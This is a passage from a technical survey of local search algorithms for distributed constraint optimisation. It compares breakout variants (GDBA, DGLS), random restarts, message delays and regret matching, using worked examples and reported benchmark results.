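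Zivan and colleagues criticise the weights in distributed breakout for changing the problem permanently. Two other heuristics replace these weights. In distributed random breakout (DRB), an agent picks a random value when neither it nor any neighbour can improve. In DB-BAR, it returns to the value at which its own cost has been lowest so far.

Under DRB's rule, all four agents on the path redraw their values at random when they reach (B,W,W,B). By comparing gains, they then reach a cost of 0 from 14 of the 16 possible assignments, so each redraw succeeds with probability 7/8. But no agent can improve at the optimum either, so the agents redraw there too, and the solution is kept only in the record of the best assignment.

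The last heuristic works with any algorithm. All agents restart from random values, either every 80 steps or when the root detects that the total cost has not changed for 40 steps. In the second case, the root sends a restart message down the tree, and all agents restart in the same step.

### Results by problem type

Zivan and colleagues compared the algorithms on 50 problems of each type. The random problems had 120 agents with ten values each and costs from 1 to 10. The colouring problems also had 120 agents, with three colours and so many constraints that a perfect colouring was unlikely. In the scheduling problems, 90 agents had to find times for 20 meetings, with 20 time slots and travel times between meetings. All comparisons use the best assignment visited.

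| Problem type | Lowest cost | Breakout and its two replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Random, about 12 neighbours per agent | DSA-SDP | Both replacements beat breakout |
| Random, about 71 neighbours per agent | DSA-SDP, by a clear margin | DRB only matched simulated annealing (DSAN) |
| Three-colouring, about 6 neighbours per agent | DSA-SDP, with DSAN close behind | Breakout did well, and both replacements did worse than MGM |
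| Meeting scheduling | DSA-SDP and DRB, about equal | DRB was slower than DSA-SDP, and breakout did much worse |

DRB's failure on colouring may come from its rule for redrawing. Agents in a region without clashes cannot improve, so they redraw, which can only spoil the region. DB-BAR seems to have had a different problem. Zivan and colleagues think its agents cycled between stuck assignments and their old values.

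Keeping the best assignment visited helped only algorithms that explore. For breakout, DRB, DB-BAR and the new versions of DSA, the best assignment was significantly better than the final one on all four problem types. DSA, MGM and MGM-2 showed no significant difference on any type, and DSAN showed one only on colouring. On random problems, keeping the best assignment improved breakout's results considerably, but DSA and MGM still found better solutions.

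On ten-agent problems, where an exhaustive search could find the optimum, the exploring algorithms came very close to it most of the time. DRB did better than DSA-SDP on these problems.

Zivan and colleagues also tested whether DSA-SDP needs its formulas for setting probabilities. On random problems, agents with fixed probabilities did about as well, provided they still considered a worse value every 40 steps (a probability of 0.6 was best). The same fixed probabilities worked poorly on colouring and meeting scheduling. The advantage of the formulas is therefore that one setting works across different problems.

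The settings still came from trial runs, and other settings can change how the algorithms rank. In *Anytime Exploration for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, Peled and Zivan used an earlier version of DSA-SDP that accepted worse values with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.4. On dense random problems, it was the second PPIRA version that improved dramatically after 200 steps.

Restarting when the total cost had not changed for 40 steps was safe. It helped DSA, DSAN and MGM, which settle quickly, and made little difference to MGM-2, which settles slowly. It did not affect the exploring algorithms, because their cost never stayed the same for that long. Restarting every 80 steps was riskier. On the random problems, it interrupted MGM-2 so early that the result was worse than that of an ordinary run that did not keep the best assignment. But it greatly improved DB-BAR on colouring, probably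 by breaking its cycles.

### How far restarts can go

Suppose the agents on the four-agent path start from random colours, and one randomly chosen agent that can improve moves at a time. If the start has no clashes, they are already at the optimum, and if only the middle edge clashes, they are stuck. From each of the other six patterns of clashes, they reach the optimum half the time. A run therefore succeeds with probability

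$$\tfrac18 \cdot 1 + \tfrac18 \cdot 0 + \tfrac68 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

Runs are independent, so the probability that $r$ runs all fail is $2^{-r}$. This is about 1 in 1,000 after ten runs, and the first success takes two runs on average.

Mendivil, Shonkwiler and Spruill, in *An analysis of Random Restart and Iterated Improvement for Global Optimization*, count steps instead of runs. They use the probability $p_k$ that a search starts $k$ improving steps away from a local minimum, and find the speed of convergence from the positive root of

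$$p_0 x + p_1 x^2 + \dots + p_d x^{d+1} = 1$$

For the path, the starts that lead to the trap give $p_0 = 1/8$, $p_1 = 1/4$ and $p_2 = 1/8$, and the root is about 1.39. In the long run, each step reduces the chance that the agents are still searching by about 28%.

We can link $m$ copies of the path with constraints that always cost 0, so that they form one network with one root but don't affect one another. A single run then solves all of them with probability $2^{-m}$. For 20 copies, or 80 agents, this is about 1 in a million. The average run leaves 10 copies stuck, at a total cost of 10, and the best of 100 runs costs about 4.5.

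With more copies, restarts improve on the average by an even smaller percentage. The cost of a run on 2,000 copies averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 22, so the best of 100 runs costs about 944. *Iterated Local Search*, by Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, describes the same effect for large optimisation problems. As problems grow, the average local optimum stays a fixed percentage above the best solution, while the relative spread around this average shrinks, until random restarts have practically no chance of finding anything noticeably better.

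Local restarts avoid this. If each copy restarts independently until its cost is 0, all 20 copies finish after 5.7 runs on average. Lourenço and colleagues recommend a similar method, iterated local search, which changes part of a good solution, runs the local search again, and typically keeps the result if it is better. The change must be large enough that the search does not return to the same local optimum, but small enough to preserve most of the solution.

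One could redraw the colours of one of the 20 copies at a time, chosen at random, and keep the result unless the total rises. If 10 copies start out stuck, it takes about 117 redraws on average to get them all unstuck. Each redraw involves four agents, so the work is about the same as six restarts of the whole network.

Because a real network is not made of separate copies, the agents have to work out which part to restart. DRB does not distinguish stuck parts from those that are already optimal. This is easier in constraint satisfaction, where violated constraints mark the parts that still need work. *Dynamic Conflict Clustering with Lightweight Learning and Strategic Repair* (Moghaddas and Caraffini, 2026) groups agents that are connected by violated constraints, and only these groups keep searching. If a change would help one group but clash with a neighbouring group, the first group postpones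 it until the neighbour has changed. Groups that make no progress restart, and they remember recent unproductive states to avoid repeating them. On colouring problems built to have a solution, this restart raised the success rate from 37.5% to 61.1% and roughly halved the median number of messages per constraint.

This grouping does not carry over directly to DCOPs with general costs, where almost every pair of neighbours always pays something.

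### Late messages as accidental exploration

So far, the agents have exchanged messages in synchronised rounds. If messages take time, each round lasts as long as its slowest message, and a lost message can leave two agents waiting for each other forever. Agents can avoid this waiting by acting whenever a message arrives, using the last value they received from each neighbour. Some of these values will be out of date, so a move that looks like an improvement may raise the agent's own cost and the total.

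Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh (2021), in *Latency-Aware Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, tested DSA and MGM with random message delays on problems with 50 agents, using 100 problems of each type. Surprisingly, the delays led both algorithms to lower-cost assignments in most cases, although MGM lost its guarantee that the total cost never rises. When they followed a single agent, the gap between its estimated cost and its actual cost grew with the delay, so the agent was exploring unintentionally.

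The larger study, *Communication-Aware Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Rachmut, Zivan and Yeoh, 2022), supports this explanation. Agents reached worse solutions when their messages were numbered, because they explored less. This happened even though numbering let them ignore messages that arrived out of order, which should have helped them make better decisions.

Acting on every message also makes collisions more likely. If two neighbours could both improve, they both switch in the same round of ordinary DSA with probability $p^2$. If they receive $k_i$ and $k_j$ messages in quick succession and reconsider after each one, the probability becomes

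$$\big(1-(1-p)^{k_i}\big)\big(1-(1-p)^{k_j}\big)$$

For $p = 0.7$ and three messages each, this is 0.95 instead of 0.49. This fits their finding that lower values of $p$ worked better when delays were long and followed a Poisson distribution, which makes the delays similar in length.

Delaying messages has limits as a way to explore. In the 2021 study, the longest delays sometimes raised the cost, and the best length depended on the problem. The agents also sent many more messages than in the synchronous versions. In 2022, delays did not improve DSA-SDP, which already explores a lot. Losing messages helped on dense random problems, made almost no difference on sparse ones, and gave worse solutions to graph colouring problems.

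Delay also cannot move agents out of a strict local optimum. Once all messages have arrived at (B,W,W,B), every agent has correct information and no reason to move, so no agent sends a new value that could arrive late. Delays can only steer agents away from such an assignment before they settle there.

Without shared steps, the anytime framework no longer works, because "the value held in step $i$" has no common meaning. Rachmut and colleagues designed a replacement in which agents send their values up the tree along with the costs, and each parent looks for combinations in which its children's reports agree. The memory this needs can grow exponentially, but limiting each agent to 100 stored reports hardly affected the results. The agents reported better assignments than the ones they held at the end, but not always the best they had visited. If two neighbours both switch before hearing from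 each other, the assignment between the two switches may never appear in a report. The agents also lose privacy, because the root sees everyone's values instead of a sum.

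## Breakout for general costs, 2016 to 2026

Breakout raises the cost of violated constraints. In constraint satisfaction, an assignment either meets a constraint or violates it, but a general cost table gives each combination of values its own cost, without defining which ones are violations. When both assistants in the meeting problem choose 7:00, their constraint costs 9, while the best combination costs 0 and the worst 110. The constraint could count as violated because a better combination exists, or as nearly satisfied because 9 is far below 110.

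Zhang and colleagues tested breakout on scheduling problems in 2005 and preferred DSA. In 2016, Okamoto and colleagues noted that Zhang's group had not explained how they adapted breakout to numeric costs, and that later researchers assumed DSA was better and used it as their standard of comparison. Okamoto's group worked through the possible adaptations and argued that breakout's performance depends heavily on which one is used.

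### Twenty-four versions

The generalised distributed breakout algorithm (GDBA) keeps the 1996 algorithm's rounds and its rule that an agent breaks out when in a quasi-local minimum. Instead of one weight per constraint, each agent keeps a table of penalties $m_{ij}$ alongside each cost table, with one penalty for every combination of values. All penalties start at 0, and a breakout raises some of them by 1. Agents choose values by effective cost, which combines the cost and penalty tables.

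There are two ways to combine them:

$$\text{multiplicative: } f_{ij}\,(1+m_{ij}) \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } f_{ij}+m_{ij}$$

Successive breakouts raise a cost of 3 to 6, 9 and 12 under the multiplicative rule, and to 4, 5 and 6 under the additive rule. Multiplying amplifies the differences in the table and leaves a cost of 0 unchanged. Adding changes the costs more gradually, but Okamoto and colleagues warn that in the long run it can erase the original differences.

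"Distributed Breakout: Beyond Satisfaction" (2016) considers three definitions of a violated constraint: its current cost is not zero, is above the lowest entry in its cost table, or equals the highest entry. Under the first definition, a constraint whose table has no zero is always violated, so the search never settles.

The last choice is which penalties to raise, called the scope. In an agent's own copy of a table, the rows are its values and the columns are its neighbour's. A breakout can raise the single entry for the current combination, the row of the agent's current value, the column of the neighbour's current value, or the whole table. A row penalty counts against the agent's value whatever value the neighbour takes later, as in an earlier algorithm by Basharu and colleagues.

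Two ways of combining, three definitions and four scopes make 24 versions. If all costs are 0 or 1 and every table contains both, the six versions with the single-entry scope behave identically, and they are the original breakout algorithm. With general costs the versions can behave very differently, even on the meeting problem. At 7:00, an agent compares an effective cost that starts at 9 with the cost of switching alone, which starts at 110. The table gives the number of breakouts before an agent switches, under either of the first two definitions:

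| Scope | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 12 | 102 |
| Row | 12 | 102 |
| Column | never | never |
| Whole table | never | never |

Single-entry and row penalties raise the cost of staying but not the cost of switching, so after 12 multiplicative breakouts the cost of staying is 9 × 13 = 117. Column and table penalties raise both costs by the same factor or the same amount. Under the third definition no version escapes, because 9 is not the highest entry, so the agents never raise a penalty.

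### Penalties that cancel out

Okamoto and colleagues prove that two of the additive scopes, column and whole table, are useless on every problem. An agent that uses either of them always adds the same amount to all its own values, for a given value of the neighbour. Its penalty $m_{ij}(v, x_j)$ therefore does not depend on its own value $v$, and one can write it as $c_{ij}(x_j)$. The effective cost of choosing $v$ is then

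$$\sum_{j \in N(i)} \big[f_{ij}(v,x_j) + c_{ij}(x_j)\big] = \sum_{j \in N(i)} f_{ij}(v,x_j) + \sum_{j \in N(i)} c_{ij}(x_j)$$

The second sum is the same for every $v$, so it doesn't change the agent's best value or its gain. The agents keep raising penalties but move exactly as MGM agents do, so they stay at the first local optimum they reach. Six of the 24 versions therefore behave identically to MGM, which leaves at most 19 distinct algorithms, including MGM.

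The multiplicative versions of these scopes do have an effect when an agent has several constraints, because they make one constraint heavier relative to the others. On the path with weights 3, 1 and 3, a whole-table penalty on the middle edge lets agent 2 escape after three breakouts. The meeting agents have only one constraint, so there is no other constraint for it to outweigh.

In graph colouring with multiplicative penalties, the single-entry, row and column scopes give the same algorithm. Only matching colours have a nonzero cost, so penalties on other combinations multiply zero and have no effect. The whole-table scope differs because a clash between two white agents also raises the future cost of a clash between two black ones.

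### A tree where the maximum rule stays stuck

The original algorithm solves every solvable colouring problem on a tree. GDBA can fail on a tree when it uses the maximum-cost definition of a violation, as Okamoto and colleagues show with a seven-agent example. Each agent can take the value 1 or 2, and neighbours with different values have a cost of 0, so the optimum is 0. The agents start at (1,2,1,2,2,1,2), where the only clash is between agents 3 and 6. Both have value 1, which costs 1, but the same constraint would cost 2 if both had value 2.

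If agent 1 switched alone, the total would rise by 1. The rise would be 3 for agent 2 or 3, and 2 for any of the other four. Every agent is therefore in a quasi-local minimum and tries to break out. The clash costs less than the highest entry in its table, so it does not count as violated, and every other constraint costs 0. No penalty ever rises, so the agents never move, whatever the manner and scope of the penalties.

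The same failure can occur with only four agents. Suppose the middle edge of the 3, 1, 3 path costs 1 if both its agents are white and 2 if both are black. At (B,W,W,B) the agents are stuck, and no constraint ever counts as violated under the maximum rule.

Okamoto and colleagues conclude that stating a problem with more detailed costs can make it harder for the agents to solve. An optimum of 0 means that every constraint can hold at once, so the agents could have ignored the weights and solved the problem with the original algorithm.

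### The 2016 experiments

Okamoto and colleagues ran all 24 versions on random problems, weighted colouring and meeting scheduling, usually with 200 agents, and averaged the results over 200 problems of each type. Every run lasted 2,000 steps, where a step is one exchange of messages, so a GDBA agent could move only on every other step. All the algorithms recorded the best assignment visited.

In the random problems, each pair of agents shared a constraint with probability 0.1, and each agent had ten values. Costs ran from 1 to 10, and Okamoto and colleagues left out 0 to make the problems unlike constraint satisfaction. The version that reached the lowest costs applied multiplicative penalties to a constraint's whole cost table whenever its cost was above its minimum. It was ahead of the other 23 versions within 500 steps, and it also did best on the other two problem types.

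Under the non-zero and above-minimum definitions, the column and table scopes did best. With additive penalties, those scopes are equivalent to MGM, which has no breakouts, so the other additive versions under these definitions did worse than plain MGM. Row penalties usually led the agents to explore poor assignments. Breaking out at every opportunity is evidently not a good policy by itself. The most conservative version, which used additive penalties on single entries with the maximum rule, broke out rarely and kept finding slightly better assignments throughout the run.

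They then compared the best version with MGM, MGM-2, simulated annealing (DSAN), DSA and two algorithms of a different kind, Max-sum and an approximate version of DPOP. In Max-sum, agents exchange estimates of the constraint costs that each possible value would cause in the rest of the network, rather than their current values.

| Problem | Strongest competitors | Result for the best GDBA version |
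|---|---|---|
| Random, costs 1 to 10 | DSA, $p = 0.8$ | Lower cost than DSA within 500 steps, and still improving slowly |
| Three-colouring, density 0.05, clashes costing 1 to 10 | DSA, $p = 0.8$, and DSAN | Lower cost than all of them within 750 steps |
| 50 meetings, 200 people, 40 time slots | DSA, $p = 0.4$, and DSAN | Equal final cost, reached faster |

In the scheduling problems, participants incurred penalties for inconvenient times as well as for missing part of a meeting. GDBA behaved almost exactly like MGM and its final solutions were only slightly better, so most of its improvement came from greedy search.

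DSA needed a different $p$ for different problems. With 0.8 it was the best competitor on the first two types and did poorly on scheduling, and with 0.4 it was the best competitor on scheduling and did poorly on the first two. GDBA used one version for everything, which Okamoto and colleagues count in its favour. But they chose that version out of 24 on the same three types of problem, so GDBA also had some tuning.

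### Why equal penalties do nothing

Deng and colleagues found in 2025 that the best version of GDBA was often hardly better than DSA on general costs. To find out why, they tracked the penalties during runs on sparse random DCOPs, where GDBA did badly, and on meeting scheduling problems, where it did well. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026.

On the random problems, the average penalty grew linearly because the agents penalised almost every constraint in most rounds. The penalties also varied little between constraints. On meeting scheduling problems, they grew much more slowly and varied more.

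The cause is the rule that any cost above the minimum is a violation. With ten values per agent and costs drawn from 0 to 100, a table has 100 entries, of which on average only one or two are at the minimum, so a pair of neighbours almost never holds one of them. By contrast, six of the nine entries in a three-colouring table cost 0, the minimum. In the scheduling problems of Deng and colleagues, two meetings clash if their start times are closer than the travel time of 6 to 10 slots, and between a quarter and a half of all pairs of times have no clash.

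If every constraint has the same penalty $m$, the total effective cost is $(1+m)F(x)$. This ranks the assignments exactly as the original cost does, so the agents are stuck again in the local optimum that breakout was meant to remove.

Each new breakout also has less effect as penalties grow. Suppose all three edges of the 3, 1, 3 path already have a whole-table penalty of 100 when the agents reach (B,W,W,B). The clash on the middle edge has an effective cost of 101, which would rise to 303 if the clash moved to an outer edge. The agents need 203 breakouts to escape, compared with three when all penalties start at 0.

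Neighbours can still hold different penalties for the constraint they share, a problem the 1996 algorithm already had. When they do, local optima and pure Nash equilibria no longer coincide, as in an asymmetric DCOP. With row or column scope, the two agents' penalties differ even if both break out at the same time. For example, if agent 1 has value $a$ and agent 2 has value $x$, a column breakout by agent 1 raises the penalties on $(a,x)$ and $(b,x)$ in its copy, while agent 2 raises those on $(a,x)$ and $(a,y)$ in its own.

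### Distributed guided local search

Deng and colleagues treat GDBA as a case of guided local search, a general method for single computers. In guided local search, a designer lists features that a solution can have, such as a particular road in a delivery route. When the search gets stuck, the program penalises some of the features in the current solution and then continues, minimising the original cost plus the penalties. It normally penalises the features with the highest scores, and a feature's score rises with its cost. GDBA instead penalises everything that meets its definition of a violation.

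Their distributed guided local search (DGLS) changes three parts of GDBA. It first replaces the fixed definitions of a violation with a probability. If $\check f_{ij}$ and $\hat f_{ij}$ are the lowest and highest entries of the table, a stuck agent marks the constraint as violated with probability

$$\eta = \frac{f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) - \check f_{ij}}{\hat f_{ij} - \check f_{ij}}$$

The rule never treats a constraint as violated at its minimum cost, always does at its maximum, and has no parameter to tune. If both agents on a constraint are stuck, each independently marks it as violated with probability $\eta$. One mark is enough for a penalty, so the chance of a penalty is $1-(1-\eta)^2$, which is 75% for a constraint whose cost is halfway up its range.

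Each agent also decays its penalties, multiplying them all by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 in every round before it adds new ones. DisBO-wd did something similar for constraint satisfaction, but its weights lost only 1% per round. Deng and colleagues got the best results with $\gamma = 0.5$ on general costs, which halves a penalty in one round, and $\gamma = 0.9$ on colouring and scheduling, which halves it in under seven. Both settings used multiplicative penalties and column scope.

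Finally, an agent that marks a constraint tells the neighbour that shares it, and both make the same change to their copies. One agent's row is the other's column, so the neighbour raises the corresponding column. If both agents mark the constraint, the entry for their current combination goes up twice, so each agent subtracts 1 from that entry in its own copy.

These notices add a third message to the two that agents already send to each neighbour per round. Agents might be able to send each notice with the next value message instead. An agent marks constraints only when neither it nor any neighbour is about to move, so both agents on the constraint still hold the same values in the next round.

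### The bound and the potential

No penalty can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case an entry goes up in every round, and after $k$ rounds its penalty is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} < \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The limit on a penalty is 2 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$, but most penalties stay well below it. If a constraint's penalty rises with probability $q$ each round, it settles at an average of $q/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, a constraint with $q = 0.1$ eventually counts about twice its original cost, and one with $q = 0.8$ about nine times. Penalties can therefore stay different from one another under DGLS, which they did not under GDBA on random problems.

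Deng and colleagues also prove that the agents play a potential game in every round. They first show that the two copies of each penalty table are always equal. Both copies start at 0, and in each round both agents multiply their copies by the same $\gamma$ and then make the same increases, since each knows its own marks and its neighbour's.

Let $e_{ij}$ be the effective cost of a constraint, and let the potential be the total effective cost

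$$\Phi(x) = \sum_{(i,j)} e_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Both agents on a constraint have the same cost for it, so the argument for the original costs also applies to $\Phi$, and the local optima of $\Phi$ are again the pure Nash equilibria.

This holds for the penalties of one round. In the next round $\Phi$ is a different function, so a series of moves that each lower the current $\Phi$ need not lower any fixed quantity, including the original cost. A breakout is in fact meant to make agents accept a move that raises the original cost. In MGM the potential is the total cost, so it cannot rise and the agents must stop. DGLS agents may keep moving forever, and only the record of the best assignment keeps the result from getting worse.

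With multiplicative penalties and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound on penalties keeps the effective cost of any assignment between one and three times its original cost. An assignment that minimises $\Phi$ globally therefore costs at most three times the optimum. This does not guarantee the quality of the agents' solution, because they only find local optima of $\Phi$, which can be much worse.

### Decay on the four-agent path

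The path with weights 3, 1 and 3 shows a drawback of decay. At (B,W,W,B) the middle edge clashes. Its cost of 1 is the highest in its table, so $\eta = 1$ and the agents penalise it in every round. The other edges cost 0 and are never violated. Agent 2 or agent 3 moves once the effective cost of the clash exceeds 3. This requires a penalty above 2, whether the penalty is additive on the single entry or multiplicative with any scope.

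| Breakouts | Penalty, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Effective cost of the clash | Penalty, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Effective cost of the clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.71 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 2.875 | escaped | |
| limit | 2 | 3 | | |

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the agents escape after the third breakout and go on to a cost of 0, as they do without decay.

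With $\gamma = 0.5$ the penalty approaches 2 but never reaches it, so the agents stay in the trap forever. The same happens with any smaller $\gamma$. If the outer edges have weight $w$ and the middle edge has weight 1, the agents can escape only if $1/(1-\gamma) > w - 1$. Even with $\gamma = 0.9$, they stay trapped when $w$ is 11 or more. Without decay, they always escape eventually because the penalties grow without limit.

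The size of the costs also matters if penalties are additive. With weights 30, 10 and 30, an additive penalty has to exceed 20, which is impossible for $\gamma = 0.9$. A multiplicative penalty still only has to exceed 2.

In the meeting problem, DGLS fails at both recommended penalty limits, 2 and 10, because an agent at 7:00 needs a multiplicative penalty above 11.2. The penalty would also rise slowly. A constraint with cost 9 in a table that goes up to 110 has an $\eta$ of only 8%, so the rule treats it as nearly satisfied. A few prohibitive entries in a table can therefore hide a difference that matters.

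However, a limit on penalties protects good assignments as well as bad ones. In the triangle with weights 3, 1 and 3, the agents at the optimum (B,W,W) face the same numbers as in the trap. With $\gamma = 0.9$ they leave the optimum after three breakouts, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ they stay.

This fits the settings that Deng and colleagues found best. The best setting for colouring problems was 0.9. These problems contain many traps like the one on the path, where an agent's current cost is small compared with the cost of any alternative. On random costs, an agent with a dozen neighbours usually has several values whose local costs are within a few per cent of each other, so small penalties are enough to make it move.

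### Benchmarks and ablation

Deng and colleagues tested DGLS on 100 problems of each type, with 20 runs of 1,000 rounds on each problem. They compared the best assignments it visited with those visited by DSA with $p = 0.8$, MGM-2, the best 2016 version of GDBA, and damped Max-sum. In damped Max-sum, each new message is a weighted average of the previous message and the newly computed one, which helps on networks with cycles. The damping factor is the weight of the previous message, and they used 0.7 and 0.9.

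The random, scale-free and grid problems had ten values per agent and costs from 0 to 100. In a scale-free network, a few agents have very many neighbours. The grids had 10 by 10 agents, and the other two types had 120. The colouring problems also had 120 agents, with clashes costing 1 to 100, and the scheduling problems had 20 meetings, 20 time slots and 90 people who each attended two meetings.

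| Problem type | DGLS against damped Max-sum | GDBA |
|---|---|---|
| Random, sparse and dense | about equal or slightly better | worse than DSA on the sparse problems |
| Scale-free | about equal or slightly better | worst of all |
| Grid | 3.77% to 6.03% better | worst of all |
| Meeting scheduling | 5.47% to 9.45% better | second to DGLS |
| Weighted three-colouring | 61.24% to 66.30% better | second to DGLS |

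DGLS also beat the other local search algorithms on every problem type. On sparse random problems it overtook the others after about 50 rounds. This early lead would be smaller if measured in messages instead of rounds, since DGLS agents may send three messages per neighbour in a round and DSA agents send one. The extra messages are less likely to explain the gap in final quality, because DSA usually settles long before 1,000 rounds.

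On dense random problems, GDBA came closer to DGLS. Deng and colleagues explain that constraints there have higher costs on average, so DGLS agents penalise them more often and behave more like GDBA agents. This agrees with the diagnosis, since the two algorithms should differ most where many constraints have low costs that are still above their minimum.

Experiments on the sparse random problems removed one of the three changes at a time. They used the whole-table scope with $\gamma = 0.5$, because removing all three changes from this version gives exactly the best GDBA version. Without the new rule for violations, DGLS was only slightly better than DSA. Without decay, it did better than that but improved much more slowly than the full algorithm. It remained strong without the notices between neighbours, and adding them brought a moderate but consistent gain.

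The theorem about potential games therefore depends on the part that contributes least. Decay may explain why that part contributes so little, since it also shrinks any difference between neighbours' penalties. If one agent raises a penalty and the other does not, the difference of 1 falls to 0.5 in the next round and to 0.25 after that, whereas in GDBA it stays until something else offsets it. Deng and colleagues ran this test on only one problem type, and with a different scope from the versions they recommend.

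The comparison also omits some strong algorithms, including DSA-SDP, the version of DSA that did best in the 2014 experiments of Zivan and colleagues, and DPSA, which learns its temperature. So far, only Deng and colleagues have reported results for DGLS.

### Does the 2016 algorithm beat DSA on random problems?

Okamoto and colleagues found that GDBA beat DSA on sparse random problems, but Deng and colleagues found the opposite. Both studies used the same version of GDBA and set $p = 0.8$ for DSA. Both also compared the best assignments visited, so the difference does not come from which assignments they recorded.

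A third team, Mahmud and colleagues, compared GDBA with its own algorithms, so it had no reason to favour GDBA. One paper tested GDBA against DPSA. An earlier paper, *AED* (2019), tested it against an evolutionary algorithm that keeps and recombines many assignments. Both papers used ten values per agent, costs from 1 to 100 and DSA-C with $p = 0.8$. The table gives average costs.

| Tests | Agents | Density | DSA | GDBA | GDBA lower by |
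|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSA | 25 | 0.1 | 432 | 386 | 10.6% |
| DPSA | 50 | 0.1 | 2,605 | 2,475 | 5.0% |
| DPSA | 75 | 0.1 | 7,089 | 6,867 | 3.1% |
| *AED* | 70 | 0.1 | 6,076 | 5,770 | 5.0% |
| DPSA | 25 | 0.6 | 5,725 | 5,465 | 4.5% |
| DPSA | 50 | 0.6 | 27,163 | 26,950 | 0.8% |
| DPSA | 75 | 0.6 | 65,519 | 65,156 | 0.6% |
| *AED* | 70 | 0.6 | 56,799 | 56,051 | 1.3% |

GDBA was better in all eight settings, but in the DPSA tests its lead shrank as the problems grew. This could be partly because those tests had a time limit of 500 milliseconds, which allows fewer rounds on larger problems and so favours algorithms that settle fast. The *AED* runs lasted 4 seconds on the sparse problems and 25 seconds on the dense ones, and GDBA's lead was larger there than in the DPSA tests with 75 agents.

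Neither the range of costs nor the number of agents can explain the conflict by itself. With costs from 1 to 10, about ten of the 100 entries in a table are at the minimum, so GDBA penalises more selectively than with costs from 0 to 100. But GDBA also won with costs from 1 to 100. The number of agents is not enough either, since Okamoto and colleagues had 200 and Deng and colleagues had 120.

The results would be consistent if GDBA loses its advantage only on problems that are both large and have a wide range of costs. GDBA won on large problems with few cost levels and on small ones with many, but lost on large, sparse problems with many. Testing this would require varying problem size and cost range separately with the same code.

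Differences between implementations could be another source of disagreement. Okamoto and colleagues define violations by the original costs in their text, but their pseudocode tests the effective cost. Under the pseudocode, with whole-table penalties, a constraint that has been penalised once would count as violated even at its minimum, unless that minimum is 0. Two groups following the paper could therefore have built different algorithms, and the one built from the pseudocode would penalise even more indiscriminately.

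Comparisons of GDBA with DSA-SDP are also mixed. In *Large-scale, Dynamic and Distributed Coalition Formation with Spatial and Temporal Constraints*, Capezzuto (2021) interpreted earlier results as showing similar performance. In the DPSA tests, DSA-SDP had lower costs than GDBA for all three problem sizes at density 0.1 (for example, 6,711 against 6,867 with 75 agents), but higher costs for all three at density 0.6.

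These tests agree that GDBA does better than DSA on weighted colouring. In *AED*, GDBA reached an average cost of 310 and DSA 781 on problems with 120 agents and clashes costing 1 to 100. GDBA also did better on colouring in the DPSA tests and in those of Okamoto and colleagues and of Deng and colleagues. Two thirds of the entries in a colouring table are at the minimum, so even the 2016 rule leaves most satisfied constraints alone.

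## Learning from regret: from regret matching to the 2026 results

Breakout agents remember where they got stuck by changing the costs. Agents can also leave the costs alone and remember how well each of their values would have done. An agent's regret for a value is the amount it would have saved by holding that value in every past round, if its neighbours had done exactly what they did. With $x^t$ for the assignment in round $t$, agent $i$'s regret for value $v$ after $T$ rounds is

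$$R_i^T(v) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, c_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t) - c_i(v, x_{-i}^t) \,\big]$$

A positive regret means that $v$ would have had a lower cost than what the agent did. To update this total, an agent needs only its neighbours' current values, as in DSA.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed that players choose with probabilities proportional to their regrets. In the form that most DCOP papers use, an agent draws its next value with probability

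$$P(v) = \frac{\max(0,\,R_i(v))}{\sum_{v'} \max(0,\,R_i(v'))}$$

If no value has a positive regret, the agent picks one uniformly at random.

### Leaving a best reply

On the path with weights 3, 1 and 3, suppose all four agents start white. The table follows agent 2.

| Round | Assignment | Agent 2's cost | Cost with the other colour | Regret for black | Regret for white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
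| 1 | (W,W,W,W) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | (B,B,B,B) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | (B,W,W,B) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

After round 1, every agent's only regret is not having chosen black, so all four switch to black together. DSA agents with $p = 1$ would keep switching colours forever, but here each agent has equal regret for both colours after round 2, so it picks a colour at random in round 3. Suppose they land in the trap.

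Agent 2's best reply is now white, and a DSA or MGM agent would stay white. But agent 2 still has a regret of 2 for black from earlier rounds, so it turns black with probability 2/6, or 1/3. Agent 3 turns black with the same probability, so exactly one of them moves with probability 4/9.

They get few such chances. With probability 4/9 neither agent moves, and a second round in the trap lowers the regret for black to 0. Agents 2 and 3 then choose white with certainty, and the search is permanently stuck. In Breakout, by contrast, the pressure to leave grows with every round spent in the trap.

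If the agents start at an optimal colouring, none of them has a positive regret, so they all redraw uniformly at random in round 2. The agents therefore need to record the best assignment they have visited.

### What no-regret play guarantees

Under regret matching, an agent's largest regret after $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the agent does about as well as if it had held its best single value throughout. An algorithm with this property is called a no-regret algorithm.

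If every agent uses a no-regret rule, the share of rounds spent at each assignment approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over whole assignments under which no agent expects to lower its local cost by committing to one fixed value before the draw. Hart and Mas-Colell's original procedure keeps a separate regret for each pair of current and alternative values, and it leads to the narrower set of correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains even by following a rule such as "whenever I would play black, play white".

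Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but many coarse correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria, and some are poor. In colouring problems, the guarantee is weak. Whatever colours the neighbours hold, each neighbour clashes with exactly one of an agent's $q$ colours. The agent's costs under the $q$ colours therefore add up to the total weight of its edges, and its best fixed colour costs at most $1/q$ of that weight. Summing over the agents shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium has an average total cost of at most $1/q$ of all the weight in the network.

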